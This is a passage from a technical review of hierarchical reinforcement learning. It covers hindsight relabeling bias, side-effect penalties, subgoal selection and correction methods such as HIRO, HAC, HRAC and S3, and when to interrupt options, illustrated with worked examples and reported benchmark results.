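| Cell 1 | 0 | −1.9 |

When the manager changes the goal from cell 3 to cell 1, the worker turns around on its next move, without retraining. The estimates also treat the current goal as fixed, so they give the worker no incentive to stop the manager from changing it.

No input can switch off a permanent subgoal reward, such as the +1 at the instrumental goal in the three-state example by Marklund and colleagues. Similarly, the manager can stop calling a worker with a fixed pseudo-reward at cell 3, but can't send that worker to another cell.

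The difference only holds if the network uses its goal input. A worker trained on a single goal could learn to ignore the input and keep going to the old goal whatever the manager commanded. Relabeling makes this less likely because the same move gets different rewards under different goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that the arm learned faster when it practiced with varied goals than with one, and they recommend varied goals even when only one matters.

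### Why relabeling favours risky routes

Hindsight relabeling bases new goals on what happened, which causes a bias when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a safe six-move route or a one-move shortcut. The shortcut works a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves the robot stuck for good.

With the same rewards as before, the safe route is worth −4.10 and the shortcut is worth 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × (−10) = −7.5. Suppose the robot tries the shortcut 100 times and stores four relabeled copies of each attempt. The 25 successes add 100 more for the same goal. But the copies of the 75 failures are stored under a different goal, the place where the robot got stuck. The data for the original goal therefore contain 125 successes and 75 failures. The shortcut seems to work 62.5% of the time and to be worth −3.75, so the robot takes it.

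Kaelbling's rule avoids this bias because it updates every goal after every move, whether or not the agent went on to reach it.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that relabeling is unbiased if the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. They also construct a case where it fails badly by adding an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Relabeling treats the jump as a good way to reach whichever state the agent lands in, so the agent learns to jump every time.

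*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) corrects the bias by weighting each stored move. In the shortcut example, successes make up 62.5% of the data but should make up 25%, so each gets a weight of 25/62.5 = 0.4. Failures make up 37.5% but should make up 75%, so each gets a weight of 75/37.5 = 2. The weighted totals are 50 for successes and 150 for failures, which restores the true success rate of 25%. A real agent doesn't have the true rate, so USHER also trains the network to predict which states the agent will reach later.

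In a driving simulation, a car trained with ordinary relabeling ran a red light, while the car trained with USHER waited. USHER also raised the success rate of a robot throwing a ball in unpredictable wind from 55% to 75%. In another test, a wheeled robot could take a short route that was sometimes blocked. When the route was blocked, the robot trained with ordinary relabeling kept driving into the obstacle, but the one trained with USHER hit it once and went around. In simulation, the success rate was about 50% with ordinary relabeling and nearly 100% with USHER. On a physical robot, USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and ordinary relabeling reached 4, but there were too few trials to show much.

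USHER did as well as ordinary relabeling on deterministic arm tasks, but it needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per training update. Its guarantee also requires the state to include everything that affects what happens next. Blier and Ollivier's methods avoid the bias without relabeling, but their updates vary more from sample to sample. When Schramm and colleagues tested one of the methods on a simple reaching task, it did much worse than USHER.

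Learning from recordings can add a second source of optimism. Many of these methods learn a value for each state without considering the agent's action. They give more weight to outcomes that are better than expected than to those that are worse, so that the value reflects the best behaviour in the recordings. But this also overestimates the value when the better outcomes were due to luck. If better outcomes get nine times the weight of worse ones, the 25 successes and 75 failures of the shortcut produce an estimate of −2.5, even without relabeling. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own method, whose performance dropped in a maze with random teleports. The drop was smaller than for a comparable method because only the upper level of its method ignores actions.

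Bae and colleagues designed BGP to avoid unreliable routes. It first finds states after which the recordings diverge and uses them as landmarks. It then plans a route between landmarks and checks where each one could lead. In the teleport maze, a black hole sends the agent to one of three exits at random, and one of these can leave it unable to reach the goal. BGP gives any route through the hole an infinite cost, so the planner chooses another route.

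Bae and colleagues report large improvements over earlier methods, especially on long tasks with random events. The advantage depends on the task, however, since BGP reached 90% of its goals on the large maze where HIQL reached 91%. The rule is also very cautious, because Bae and colleagues make the cost infinite if there is any recorded chance of a dead end. A planner would therefore reject a shortcut whether the risk was 1% or 75%.

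### Side effects that the goal doesn't mention

In Andrychowicz and colleagues' tasks, the goal specifies only where the object should be, so the robot arm can finish in any position and disturb anything else on the way. If a 4-step route knocks over a glass and a 6-step route goes around it, the shorter route is worth −2.71 and the longer one −4.10, so the arm knocks over the glass. Further training won't change this, because both values are correct for the given goal.

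The designer could add the glass to the goal, but detailed goals are harder to reach. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) compares two kinds of goal on OGBench tasks with blocks and other objects. Workers whose goals specified the complete state, including the robot's joints, gripper and speed, succeeded 24.5% of the time, averaged over several learning algorithms. Workers whose goals specified only the variables used to judge success reached 60.6%. In simple mazes, where the state contains almost nothing irrelevant, the two kinds of goal gave nearly the same results.

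Vélez García and colleagues' own method adds a list of ones and zeros to each goal, marking which variables count. The worker trains with many different lists, and the user can choose a new one with each command. The method succeeded 55.0% of the time on the same tasks, but some combinations of variables remained difficult, such as matching both the position and the orientation of a cube. When a glass is nearby, a manager could use such a list to make the glass's position part of the goal. Even a complete goal describes only the final state, so the robot could still move the glass out of the way and put it back, or bump into someone who then walks off.

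A penalty for side effects can also cover the route to the goal. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) has the agent compare the estimated value of each action with that of doing nothing at that moment, and penalises the agent if the action is worse. Because the comparison is with inaction at each step, the agent isn't penalised for changes it didn't cause, or more than once for the same action.

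In the glass example, the penalty has to be larger than the shorter route's advantage of about 1.4. The penalty would work with relabeling, because the damage doesn't depend on the goal and the program could copy the penalty unchanged. But the agent has to estimate how bad the damage is, and it won't receive a penalty for any harm it leaves out of its estimates.

### Goals far from the training data

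A universal value function outputs a number for any goal, even one unlike anything in its training data, and nothing in the output indicates that the number may be wrong. The 24% score in the fourth room shows how poor the resulting policy can be. A fairly small amount of extra training on the new goals can fix this. In one of Schaul and colleagues' tests, a network already trained on other goals needed about 1,000 examples to do well on new ones, compared with 100,000 for a network that started from scratch.

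Distance causes errors even on familiar ground. The value of a far-off goal depends on a long chain of estimates, each based on the next, and their errors can accumulate. One remedy is to build the estimate from shorter routes. *GTRL* (2026) notes that in a deterministic environment, the best route to a goal is at least as good as any route through a given intermediate state w:

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

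If the worker can reach an intermediate state w from the start with a value of 0.6, and the goal from w with a value of 0.5, the goal's value from the start must be at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. BGP uses a similar idea. It adds up estimates between neighbouring landmarks and trains the worker only on short stretches of the recordings.

Kaelbling had already used landmarks in 1993 to reduce the number of goals the agent had to learn. The agent learned to reach only the cells in its own region and the landmarks of neighbouring regions. For a distant goal, it aimed at the next landmark on the way and chose a new one when it crossed into another region. It learned faster at first than the agent that stored every goal, and its program ran more than three times as fast. But it eventually reached somewhat fewer goals in the same number of steps, partly because its routes bent towards the landmarks.

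## Choosing subgoals the worker can reach

A worker that can reach almost any goal still depends on its manager to choose useful ones. In the cup-fetching robot, the manager's choice can go wrong in three ways:

- The subgoal is unreachable. The manager sends the robot to a locked door, and the worker uses up its time trying to get there.
- The subgoal is reachable but doesn't help. The worker gets to the garden door every time, but there are no cups in the garden.
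- The manager's information is out of date. The worker can now reach the kitchen, but the manager still avoids that command because it keeps learning from old failures.

### Correcting old records

For each decision, the manager stores the starting state, the subgoal, the task reward collected on the way, and the state where the worker ended up. These records can become outdated, because the result of a subgoal changes as the worker learns. An agent without a hierarchy can reuse its records throughout training, because the environment always responds to an action in the same way.

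One solution is to stop the worker from changing. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) uses a lower level that does not learn, so the manager's problem stays the same. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested a milder version, training the worker for 2 million steps and then freezing it. This improved performance on a simple apple-gathering task but hurt performance on harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed new skills as it reached new places.

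Their main method, HIRO, lets both levels keep learning. The manager's subgoal is a desired change in the robot's position and joints. Before the manager learns from an old record, HIRO replaces the subgoal with one that would make the current worker act as the old worker did:

1. Take ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change the worker actually achieved, and eight random subgoals near that change.
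2. For each candidate, calculate the action that the current worker would take in each recorded state.
3. Add up the squared differences between these actions and the recorded ones.
4. Use the candidate with the smallest sum, and leave the recorded reward and end state as they are.

Suppose an early worker on a line received the command +6 but took two steps of length 1 and ended at +2. The current worker covers half of the remaining distance at each step. With three of the candidates, the calculation is:

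| Candidate | Current worker's actions in the recorded states | Sum of squared differences from 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| +6 (original) | 3 and 2.5 | 6.25 |
| +2 (achieved) | 1 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| +2.5 (random) | 1.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 |

HIRO chooses +2.5. Under this command, the current worker would end at about 1.9, close to the recorded end state of 2. Under the original command, it would end at 4.5, so the manager would learn the wrong outcome for that command from the uncorrected record.

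Nachum and colleagues also tried keeping the original subgoal and weighting each record by how likely the current worker was to repeat the recorded actions, relative to the worker that took them. This is unbiased in theory, but the weight is a product of one probability ratio per step. Over ten steps, a ratio of 1.5 at each step gives a weight of about 58, and a ratio of 0.5 gives about 0.001. The resulting estimates varied too much to be useful.

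"Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. In Ant Push, a movable block stands in front of the target. Walking straight ahead jams the block in the way, so the robot has to walk around it and push it aside. In Ant Fall, the robot has to push a block into a gap and cross over it. The best policies from 10 million steps of training succeeded 99% of the time in a maze, 92% in Ant Push and 66% in Ant Fall. Without the correction, the agent did quite well on the easier tasks but much worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall. An agent without a hierarchy made almost no progress on any of the tasks.

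HIRO's correction changes which subgoal the manager learns about. In the example, the manager learns about +2.5 but gets no direct information about +6, the subgoal it chose. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, address this by learning from single steps, each of which can help to evaluate any subgoal, as in Kaelbling's method. Their value function also takes as input the number of steps t until the manager chooses again:

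value of an action = task reward + value of the same subgoal with t − 1 steps left

When t = 1, the last term is instead γ times the value of the manager's next choice. The method evaluates +6 using the value of the action the current worker would take under +6.

Liu and Jing combine this with HIRO-style relabeling. After 10 million steps, their agent succeeded in 32.8% of attempts at Ant Fall, compared with 9.6% for their own version of HIRO. On Ant Push the rates were 14% and 0%, but with only five pairs of runs, the difference could be due to chance. Their HIRO scores are also far below the original ones, perhaps partly because Nachum and colleagues reported the best policy found during training. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one paper than between papers.

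### Training the manager as if the worker were perfect

In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) take a different approach, called Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which replaces the manager's subgoal with the state the worker actually reached. In the line example, HAC would store +2, as if the manager had asked for +2 and a perfect worker had delivered it. Because a perfect worker never changes, the manager can start learning a good sequence of subgoals while the real worker still performs poorly.

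Replacing the subgoal, as HAC does, only works if the manager's reward doesn't depend on the worker's route. HAC's manager receives −1 for each subgoal, or 0 if the agent reaches the final goal. Liu and Jing point out that two workers could reach the same place after collecting task rewards of 1 and 10, and replacing the subgoal doesn't make those results interchangeable. HAC's correction therefore can't handle a penalty along the way, such as the cell with a task reward of −50.

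The corrected records contain only subgoals that the worker reached, so the manager learns nothing about subgoals that are too far away, and its value network may overrate them. Levy and colleagues solve this with subgoal testing. In their experiments, they test 30% of subgoals by having the lower levels follow their current policies exactly, without the random variation used for exploration. If the worker doesn't reach a tested subgoal within H actions, the manager receives a reward of −H with a discount factor of 0, so later events don't affect the penalty.

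Suppose H = 5 and the manager picks a distant flag as the next subgoal. The worker misses it in a test, so the manager learns a value of −5 for that choice. Without discounting, a route to the same flag through three nearer subgoals is worth −1 − 1 + 0 = −2, so the manager prefers it.

If a perfect worker could reach a subgoal but the current one can't, the manager learns a weighted average of the values from corrected records and failed tests. With nine corrected records worth −2 each for every failed test worth −5, the average is (9 × (−2) − 5) / 10 = −2.3. The manager then slightly prefers an equally short route that the worker can already follow, but it doesn't rule out the harder one.

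When Levy and colleagues removed the tests, the manager always learned to set impossible subgoals and assign them high values. Penalising every missed subgoal, including misses caused by exploration, also performed much worse, probably because it led the manager to choose very close subgoals, which made plans longer.

HAC beat HIRO on all three simulated robot tasks where Levy and colleagues compared them. But HAC also relabels the worker's goals, which HIRO does not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the manager's correction. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two methods' corrections within one system, on a U-shaped Ant maze. Both corrections sped up learning, but HIRO's worked better.

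Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, argue that hindsight relabeling is harmful at the manager's level because it turns every failure into an apparent success. Their method keeps the original subgoal in the record. If the robot sets out for the kitchen by way of the hall and gets stuck on the stairs, the method stores two results:

- "Go to the kitchen" earned nothing, and the episode ended there.
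- "Go to the hall" succeeded, with whatever task reward the robot collected on the way.

The manager learns to avoid the kitchen for now but can still use the hall. Storing zero discourages a subgoal only if success would have earned more than zero. If every step gave a reward of −1, a failure recorded as 0 would look better than a success. The rule also makes the manager cautious, so Hwang and colleagues add a separate exploration policy that picks a rarely visited place as the subgoal a third of the time. They report higher success rates and faster learning than earlier methods on a range of long tasks.

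### Limiting the distance to a subgoal

A designer can also stop the manager from choosing distant subgoals. In *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020) restrict the manager's choices to states that the agent could reach within k steps, where k is the number of steps until the manager's next choice. They measure distance in steps because a place just behind a wall may be close in a straight line but many steps away.

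Restricting the manager to subgoals the worker can reach before the next choice provably does not reduce performance if the environment is deterministic, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the worker is already optimal. Suppose the best subgoal is 25 steps away and the manager chooses every 10 steps. The manager can instead choose the point 10 steps along the shortest route, because an optimal worker would take the same 10 actions. *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a longer version of the paper containing this proof, shows that the loss in performance is bounded when outcomes depend on chance.

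In practice, the method, HRAC, adds a penalty to the manager's training objective:

penalty = η × max(distance / k − 1, 0)

Here η sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 10 and η = 1, a subgoal 25 steps away has a penalty of 1.5, and one 8 steps away has none. To estimate distances, the program records each pair of places that the agent has travelled between in k steps or fewer at any point in training. It then trains a network to predict whether any two places are that close.

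HRAC matched HIRO on a maze with frequent rewards and beat it on the other four tasks. It did about as well as a version with perfect information about distances. It also beat a version that gave the manager a negative reward for distant subgoals, as HAC does. Zhang and colleagues attribute this last result to the form of HRAC's penalty, which guides the manager's network more strongly than a negative reward does.

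### Preferring predictable subgoals

A nearby subgoal can still be unreliable. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, give the example of a narrow doorway and a nearby hallway junction. The worker can reach both, but it sometimes fails to get through the doorway. Their method, Stable Subgoal Selection, penalizes the manager based on how widely the worker's end states vary for a given subgoal.

A network trained alongside the agent predicts these end states as a mixture of several possible outcomes. This matters when a small difference in approach leads to a very different result. The total variance is:

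total variance = average variance within each outcome + variance between the outcomes

Suppose the worker gets through the doorway half the time, ending at position 4, and otherwise gets stuck at 0. The variance between these outcomes is 4. If the final position also varies around each outcome with a variance of 0.1, the total variance is 4.1. The junction has a total variance of 0.1 because it has one outcome, with the same variation around it.

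Srivastava and Jerath use the negative variance, multiplied by a constant, as a potential, so the manager recovers each penalty at its next decision. They say this leaves the best policy unchanged, but Ng and colleagues' proof requires a potential that depends only on the state, and this one also depends on the subgoal. Wiewiora and colleagues later extended the result to potentials like this one, provided the agent adds the potential back when it compares actions. The published pseudocode doesn't include that step, so the preference for predictable subgoals may persist after training.

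They added the penalty to HRAC and trained each agent five times for 5 million steps. The average success rates were:

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% | 79.0% | 83.2% |

The large gain on Ant Fall fits the method's purpose, because a badly placed block can make the task impossible. The results on Ant Push are much less clear. HRAC's average success rate and its standard error are both 18.0%, so essentially all its successes came from one run that succeeded about 90% of the time. The penalty made little difference in the maze, where walking is already predictable.

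The most predictable subgoal may be to stay put. Srivastava and Jerath checked for this in Ant Push. During training, the worker's end states moved closer to the manager's subgoals without collapsing to the starting point, and they moved away from the area where the robot would push the block the wrong way.

### Reachable subgoals that don't help

All these methods help the worker reach the subgoals the manager sets, but only the task reward can teach the manager which subgoals are worth setting. Suppose the worker always reaches the garden door, which leads to no reward, and reaches the kitchen door 40% of the time, which leads to a reward of 20. The kitchen door is worth 8 on average. If the manager also receives a penalty p for each miss, the kitchen door's value drops to 8 − 0.6p. This value is negative for any penalty above about 13.3, so the manager prefers the garden door, and the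 worker's success rate rises to 100% while the task reward falls to zero.

A necessary subgoal can also cause trouble if the worker reaches it in the wrong way. *VaDar* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to put a kettle and a mug on a tray. It placed the kettle but left no room for the mug, then knocked the kettle off the counter when it tried to add the mug. The problem resembles Dietterich's two doors. *VaDar* trains the robot on the values of future subgoals as well, so it has a reason to leave space.

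*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025) looks for useful subgoals by experiment. Once the agent can reach a subgoal reliably, it does so repeatedly and observes which other subgoals become reachable. In a crafting game, this shows which resources it needs to obtain others. The agent can then concentrate on subgoals that lead to the final goal rather than those that are merely easy to reach.

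### Signs in the training logs

A designer can often tell the three faults apart by recording subgoal success and task return separately:

| Fault | Subgoal success | Task return | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable subgoals | Low | Low | The manager assigns high values to subgoals that the worker keeps missing |
| Reachable but unhelpful subgoals | High | Flat | Reaching the subgoal brings no more task reward than missing it |
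| Outdated records | Often rising | Unstable or slow to improve | The current worker ends up in different places when it repeats stored commands |

The success rate should be measured against the subgoal that the manager originally set, because every attempt looks successful in HAC's corrected records. Recording the distance to each subgoal also helps, since the success rate can rise just because the manager has started to choose easier subgoals.

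A low subgoal success rate isn't always a problem. Zhang and colleagues proved that a distant subgoal can produce the same actions as a nearer one on the same route. The manager may therefore be using distant subgoals to set the worker's direction, and the worker doesn't need to reach them if task return is rising.

To check for outdated records, the designer can freeze the worker and collect new data. If the manager's predictions soon become accurate and its choices improve, changes in the worker probably caused the earlier errors. If the predictions are accurate but task return stays flat, the available subgoals may not be useful.

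Comparing the agent with one that has no subgoals can show whether the subgoals help. *SCOPE* (2025) trains agents in a text-based environment with subgoals that a language model wrote in advance. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the item names in these subgoals with other names, the agent completed 9% of its tasks, compared with 28% for an agent trained without subgoals. Subgoal success also fell sharply, so someone looking only at that measure could have concluded that the worker needed more training, when the fault was in the subgoals.

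## Deciding when to drop an unfinished subgoal

A subgoal can stop being useful before the worker reaches it. Suppose the cup-fetching robot is 2 moves from the kitchen door when it sees someone carry the last cup into the hall, which is 3 moves in the other direction. A cup is worth 20 and each move costs 1. If the robot continues to the kitchen door and then goes to the hall, it makes 2 + 5 = 7 moves and ends up with 13. If it turns around immediately, it makes 3 moves and ends up with 17.

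Under call-and-return execution, the manager has to wait until the current subgoal or option ends before choosing another, so a robot heading the wrong way can't turn around until then. Klissarov and colleagues describe this as the most widely used way to run a hierarchy. It saves computation because the manager chooses only once per option, and each choice may require a large network or a long planning calculation. The alternative is interruption, which lets the manager drop an option before it ends.

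### When interruption is guaranteed to help

Sutton and colleagues proposed a simple rule. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing with its current option o, written Q(s, o), with the value V(s) of choosing again. It drops the option if:

Q(s, o) < V(s)

In the example, 13 is less than 17, so the robot turns around.

Interrupting an option o in any state s where Q(s, o) < V(s) never lowers the expected return if the values are exact. Both values are calculated for an agent that runs every later option to its end. If the agent interrupts just once, its expected return from that state rises from Q(s, o) to V(s), and nothing else changes. If it may interrupt a second time, it again exchanges a lower value for a higher one. Each further interruption allowed under this rule never lowers the expected return, so an agent that always follows the rule does at least as well as one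 that never interrupts.

The proof assumes that the options and the policy for choosing among them stay fixed. The agent needs no further training because it can use the values it learned under call-and-return. This is convenient for engineers who already have controllers for parts of a task. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues call this situation common in robotics.

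Interruption can produce routes that no single option provides. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the guarantee to agents that maximise average reward per step. It tests interruption in a grid of rooms where the agent only has options for walking to hallways, but the goal is not in a hallway. With interruption, the agent sets off from one hallway towards another and switches options partway, when a different one becomes more valuable. It earns reward at a higher rate than an agent that finishes every walk.

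If the manager always picks the most valuable option, V(s) is the largest of the option values, so continuing the current option is never worth more than choosing again. The agent can then choose again at every step, and it will keep its current option as long as that option is the best. To save computation, it can check only every k steps. Klissarov and colleagues note that the agent's behaviour then depends on how many steps remain until the next check, as well as on the state and the current option.

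A fixed time limit takes even less computation, because the agent doesn't have to compare values. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) studies such a limit for AI agents that run machine-learning experiments and periodically restart with a fresh context. Across eleven configurations, the first five experiments after each restart made up 73.77% of the experiments and produced 97.83% of the observed gains. However, the interruption guarantee covers a fixed limit only if restarting is worth at least as much as continuing when the limit is reached.

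### How wrong values break the rule

If its value estimates are inaccurate, the agent may drop an option it should finish. Suppose two doors are 4 moves apart, each has a cup worth 20 behind it, and the robot starts halfway between them. The robot overestimates the value of any door more than 2 moves away by 5. After one move to the right, it is 1 move from the right door, which it correctly values at 19. The left door is 3 moves away and worth 17, but the robot values it at 22, so it turns around. It makes the same mistake about the right door when it is one move left of the midpoint. It walks back and forth forever, whereas under call-and-return it would have reached a cup in 2 moves.

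Wrong value estimates can also keep the agent on a bad option. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) construct a case with two options. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 3/4. If the agent tries the better option twice and gets 0 both times, which happens one time in sixteen, it estimates that option's value as 0.

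The agent in this case explores by adding a bonus to options it has rarely tried, so it sometimes proposes the better option. But its rule for dropping an option ignores the bonus. The rule compares 1/2 for continuing with 0 for the alternative, so the agent keeps its current option. It never tries the better option again, so it never corrects the estimate, and it loses an average of 1/4 per step for as long as it runs. An agent that chose again at every step, with the bonus included, would lose far less over a long run. Liu and Jing also give an opposite example, in which the current option is the best and ignoring the bonus prevents pointless exploration.

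The manager's values can also be wrong because they mistakenly include pseudo-reward. If they include a bonus of 10 for reaching the kitchen door, continuing seems to be worth 23, and the robot walks on to the empty kitchen. Interruption therefore protects against decoupling only if it compares values based on task reward alone.

### Two losses from running subtasks to the end

The end of a subtask usually determines both when the worker's reward stops accumulating and when the manager may choose a new subgoal. Liu and Jing (2026) separate the two in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. In their framework, a robot's subtask can still end at the kitchen door for training the worker, while the manager can change the subgoal at any step.

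A small grid illustrates how much reward an agent can lose by running subtasks to the end. The cells form a ring around a solid block. The agent starts on the bottom row and must reach the top-left corner, with a reward of −1 per move and no discounting. The walk takes 12 moves around the left side and 14 around the right. The manager always chooses between two subgoals, one 5 moves away in each direction.

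Two of the corners each have a 50% chance of moving the agent further when it arrives. The bottom-left corner moves it two cells up the left side, and the bottom-right corner moves it to the top-right corner, which is only 5 moves from the goal.

| Manager | Runs each subtask to its end | Re-chooses at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for running subtasks to the end | −12 | −11 |
| Trained for re-choosing at every step | −14 | −8 |

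The four returns come from the following routes:

- **−12:** The manager goes left, and its first subgoal is one cell above the bottom-left corner. If the jump carries the agent past this subgoal, the agent walks back down to it. The jump saves nothing, so the trip always takes 12 moves.
- **−11:** The same manager picks a new subgoal after the jump, and the agent continues upward. This reduces the trip to 10 moves half the time.
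- **−8:** The manager goes right and reaches the corner in 1 move. If the agent doesn't jump, it steps out of the corner and back in, which takes 2 moves, to get another chance. On average it needs one such retry, so the trip takes 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 moves.
- **−14:** The same manager has to finish each subtask, and its first subgoal is halfway up the right side. An agent that jumps to the top walks back down to the subgoal, so the trip always takes 14 moves.

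Liu and Jing call the difference between −12 and −11 execution suboptimality. It comes from finishing subtasks that are no longer the best choice, and the designer can remove it without retraining. The difference between −11 and −8 is policy suboptimality, which comes from training the manager for the wrong kind of execution. A manager trained to finish every subtask gains nothing by going right, because the jump there is useless to an agent that must then walk back.

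The two changes don't work equally well alone. In the last result, a manager trained for re-choosing but required to finish its subtasks earned a lower return than the ordinary manager.

### Why the order holds, and when it fails

Liu and Jing prove that the four returns come in the same order, with ties possible, for any two-level hierarchy in a Markov environment. They hold the workers' policies fixed, and they assume that rewards are bounded and that the task has some minimum chance of ending at each step. (The grid doesn't satisfy the last assumption, so they calculate its returns directly.)

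Each manager is the best one for the kind of execution it was trained for, so −8 must be at least as good as −11, and −12 at least as good as −14. The comparison between −11 and −12 depends on the manager's choices. If the manager is optimal, its best choice in any state is worth at least as much as continuing the current subtask, because that subtask is one of its choices. Returning control to the manager at every step therefore can't reduce the return.

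This argument can fail with three or more levels, because the top level may not be able to choose the running subtask directly. Suppose a robot is delivering a cake to an office. Its top level can choose only "go to the office" or "return to the depot". The office subtask chooses between the lift and the stairs, and its own reward depends only on speed.

The robot is heading for the lift when a queue forms, which makes the stairs faster. For the whole task, finishing the trip by lift is worth 10, taking the stairs is worth 4 because the robot may drop the cake, and returning to the depot is worth 6. If the robot finishes the current subtask, it gets 10. If it re-chooses from the top, "go to the office" now means taking the stairs, so its best option is returning to the depot for 6.

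Liu and Jing give a multilevel counterexample of this kind. They avoid the problem with a compatibility condition, which requires every choice available to a lower level to be available to the level above. If the robot's top level could choose the lift directly, it would get 10. Where the condition fails, the agent can still compare values before each switch. Another of their theorems shows that changing which level chooses next can't lower the return if the change doesn't lower the expected value at that point. Since 10 is more than 6, the robot would continue to the lift.

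### Tests with slips and teleports

Liu and Jing tested both kinds of loss on Fourrooms, a grid of four rooms, using the option-critic with either four or eight options. In one version of the grid, the agent sometimes slips to a random neighbouring cell when it moves. In the other, a move sometimes teleports it to a random free cell, and ordinary slips can also happen. The probability of the random event was 1/6, 1/3 or 1/2, giving twelve settings.

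They compared ordinary training with two methods that train the manager for re-choosing:

- The one-stage method runs each option to its end while collecting data, but updates the manager as if it could choose again at the next step. Suppose the reward is −1, γ is 0.9, and in the next state the current option is worth 5 and the best option is worth 8. If the option hasn't ended, ordinary training moves the estimate towards −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. The one-stage method moves it towards −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2.
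- The two-stage method trains normally for 500 episodes. It then freezes the options and continues to train the manager while re-choosing at every step.

The results below show the average number of steps to the goal when the probability was 1/3, with the standard deviation across ten trained policies. Lower numbers are better.

| Random event | Options | Ordinary training, run to the end | Ordinary training, re-choose | Two-stage, re-choose | One-stage, re-choose |
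|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | 48.8 ± 38.8 | 41.8 ± 35.1 | 34.0 ± 27.2 | 16.5 ± 1.8 |
| Slip | 8 | 28.9 ± 4.4 | 23.4 ± 3.2 | 18.0 ± 2.2 | 16.8 ± 2.1 |
| Teleport | 4 | 138.4 ± 34.6 | 110.2 ± 29.9 | 104.9 ± 73.4 | 72.7 ± 17.3 |
| Teleport | 8 | 131.3 ± 27.7 | 104.8 ± 18.5 | 69.6 ± 10.6 | 69.1 ± 11.6 |

In all twelve settings, re-choosing reduced the average number of steps for the ordinary policies, and the one-stage method reduced it further. The size of the improvement is less certain. With slips and four options, the one-stage method took 61% fewer steps than ordinary training with re-choosing, but the standard deviation also fell from 35.1 to 1.8, so much of that gain probably came from avoiding a few very bad policies.

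With teleports, the one-stage method's advantage grew as the random events became more common. For four options, it saved 18.6, 37.4 and 48.5 steps at the three probabilities. With slips, the advantage didn't follow a steady pattern. Liu and Jing think the two-stage method often did worse because its frozen options had little practice in the situations where the retrained manager used them.

### Tests on simulated robots

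In their tests on goal-conditioned robots, Liu and Jing trained HAC, which is trained as if the worker were perfect, in the usual way with ten random seeds. They then ran the same trained agents with and without re-choosing unfinished subgoals.

| Environment | Success, subgoals run to the end | Success, re-chosen at every step |
|---|---|---|
| AntReacher with random jumps | 49.1% ± 5.9 | 72.1% ± 2.9 |
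| AntReacher | 91.7% ± 1.4 | 94.0% ± 1.1 |
| AntFourrooms | 69.1% ± 5.7 | 71.3% ± 6.0 |
| UR5 robot arm | 73.1% ± 4.4 | 76.3% ± 4.1 |

In AntReacher, a four-legged robot has to reach a random point on a map. In the first row, the robot also had a 10% chance every 10 steps of being moved to a random place on the map. After one such jump at step 10, a robot that had to keep its old subgoal stood almost still until step 23. When the manager could choose again, it set a subgoal that suited the new position, and the robot kept moving.

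The gain of 23 percentage points is large compared with the spread between seeds, but this environment is almost ideal for interruption. Without the jumps, the gains were only 2 to 3 points. Large gains from interruption are therefore likely only where events can suddenly change which subgoal is best.

Liu and Jing also tried re-choosing in the second stage of training on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The return rose from 2257 ± 506 to 2269 ± 607 with two options, and from 2111 ± 698 to 2268 ± 636 with eight. These differences are small compared with the spread across the 50 pairs of runs. Liu and Jing warn that other algorithms may do worse with re-choosing if the manager's policy is still far from optimal.

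### Why commitment can help during training

In the Fourrooms experiments, agents that re-chose their option at every step from the start of training did worse than agents that ran each option to its end. Liu and Jing say this is because committing to an option helps the agent explore and because options learn better from complete attempts. If the manager drops the walk to the kitchen door after two steps, another option takes the next actions, and the worker may never observe what happens when it reaches the door.

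*Learning to Interrupt* (2018) found a similar pattern with a different system. Without interruption, the agent did well early in training but ended up worse. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (2017) had already suggested collecting data with one stopping rule while learning values for another.

The September paper by Liu and Jing, which also used the option-critic on Fourrooms, found mixed results when it compared learned stopping points with re-choosing at every step throughout training. With two options, the agents that learned when to stop took 12% to 24% fewer steps, but with eight options they took 11% to 37% more. Neither paper cites the other, and the reason for the different results is unclear. Commitment may help exploration in many cases, but a designer with a large set of options should test it against re-choosing.

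### Holding a subgoal inside a reasoning network

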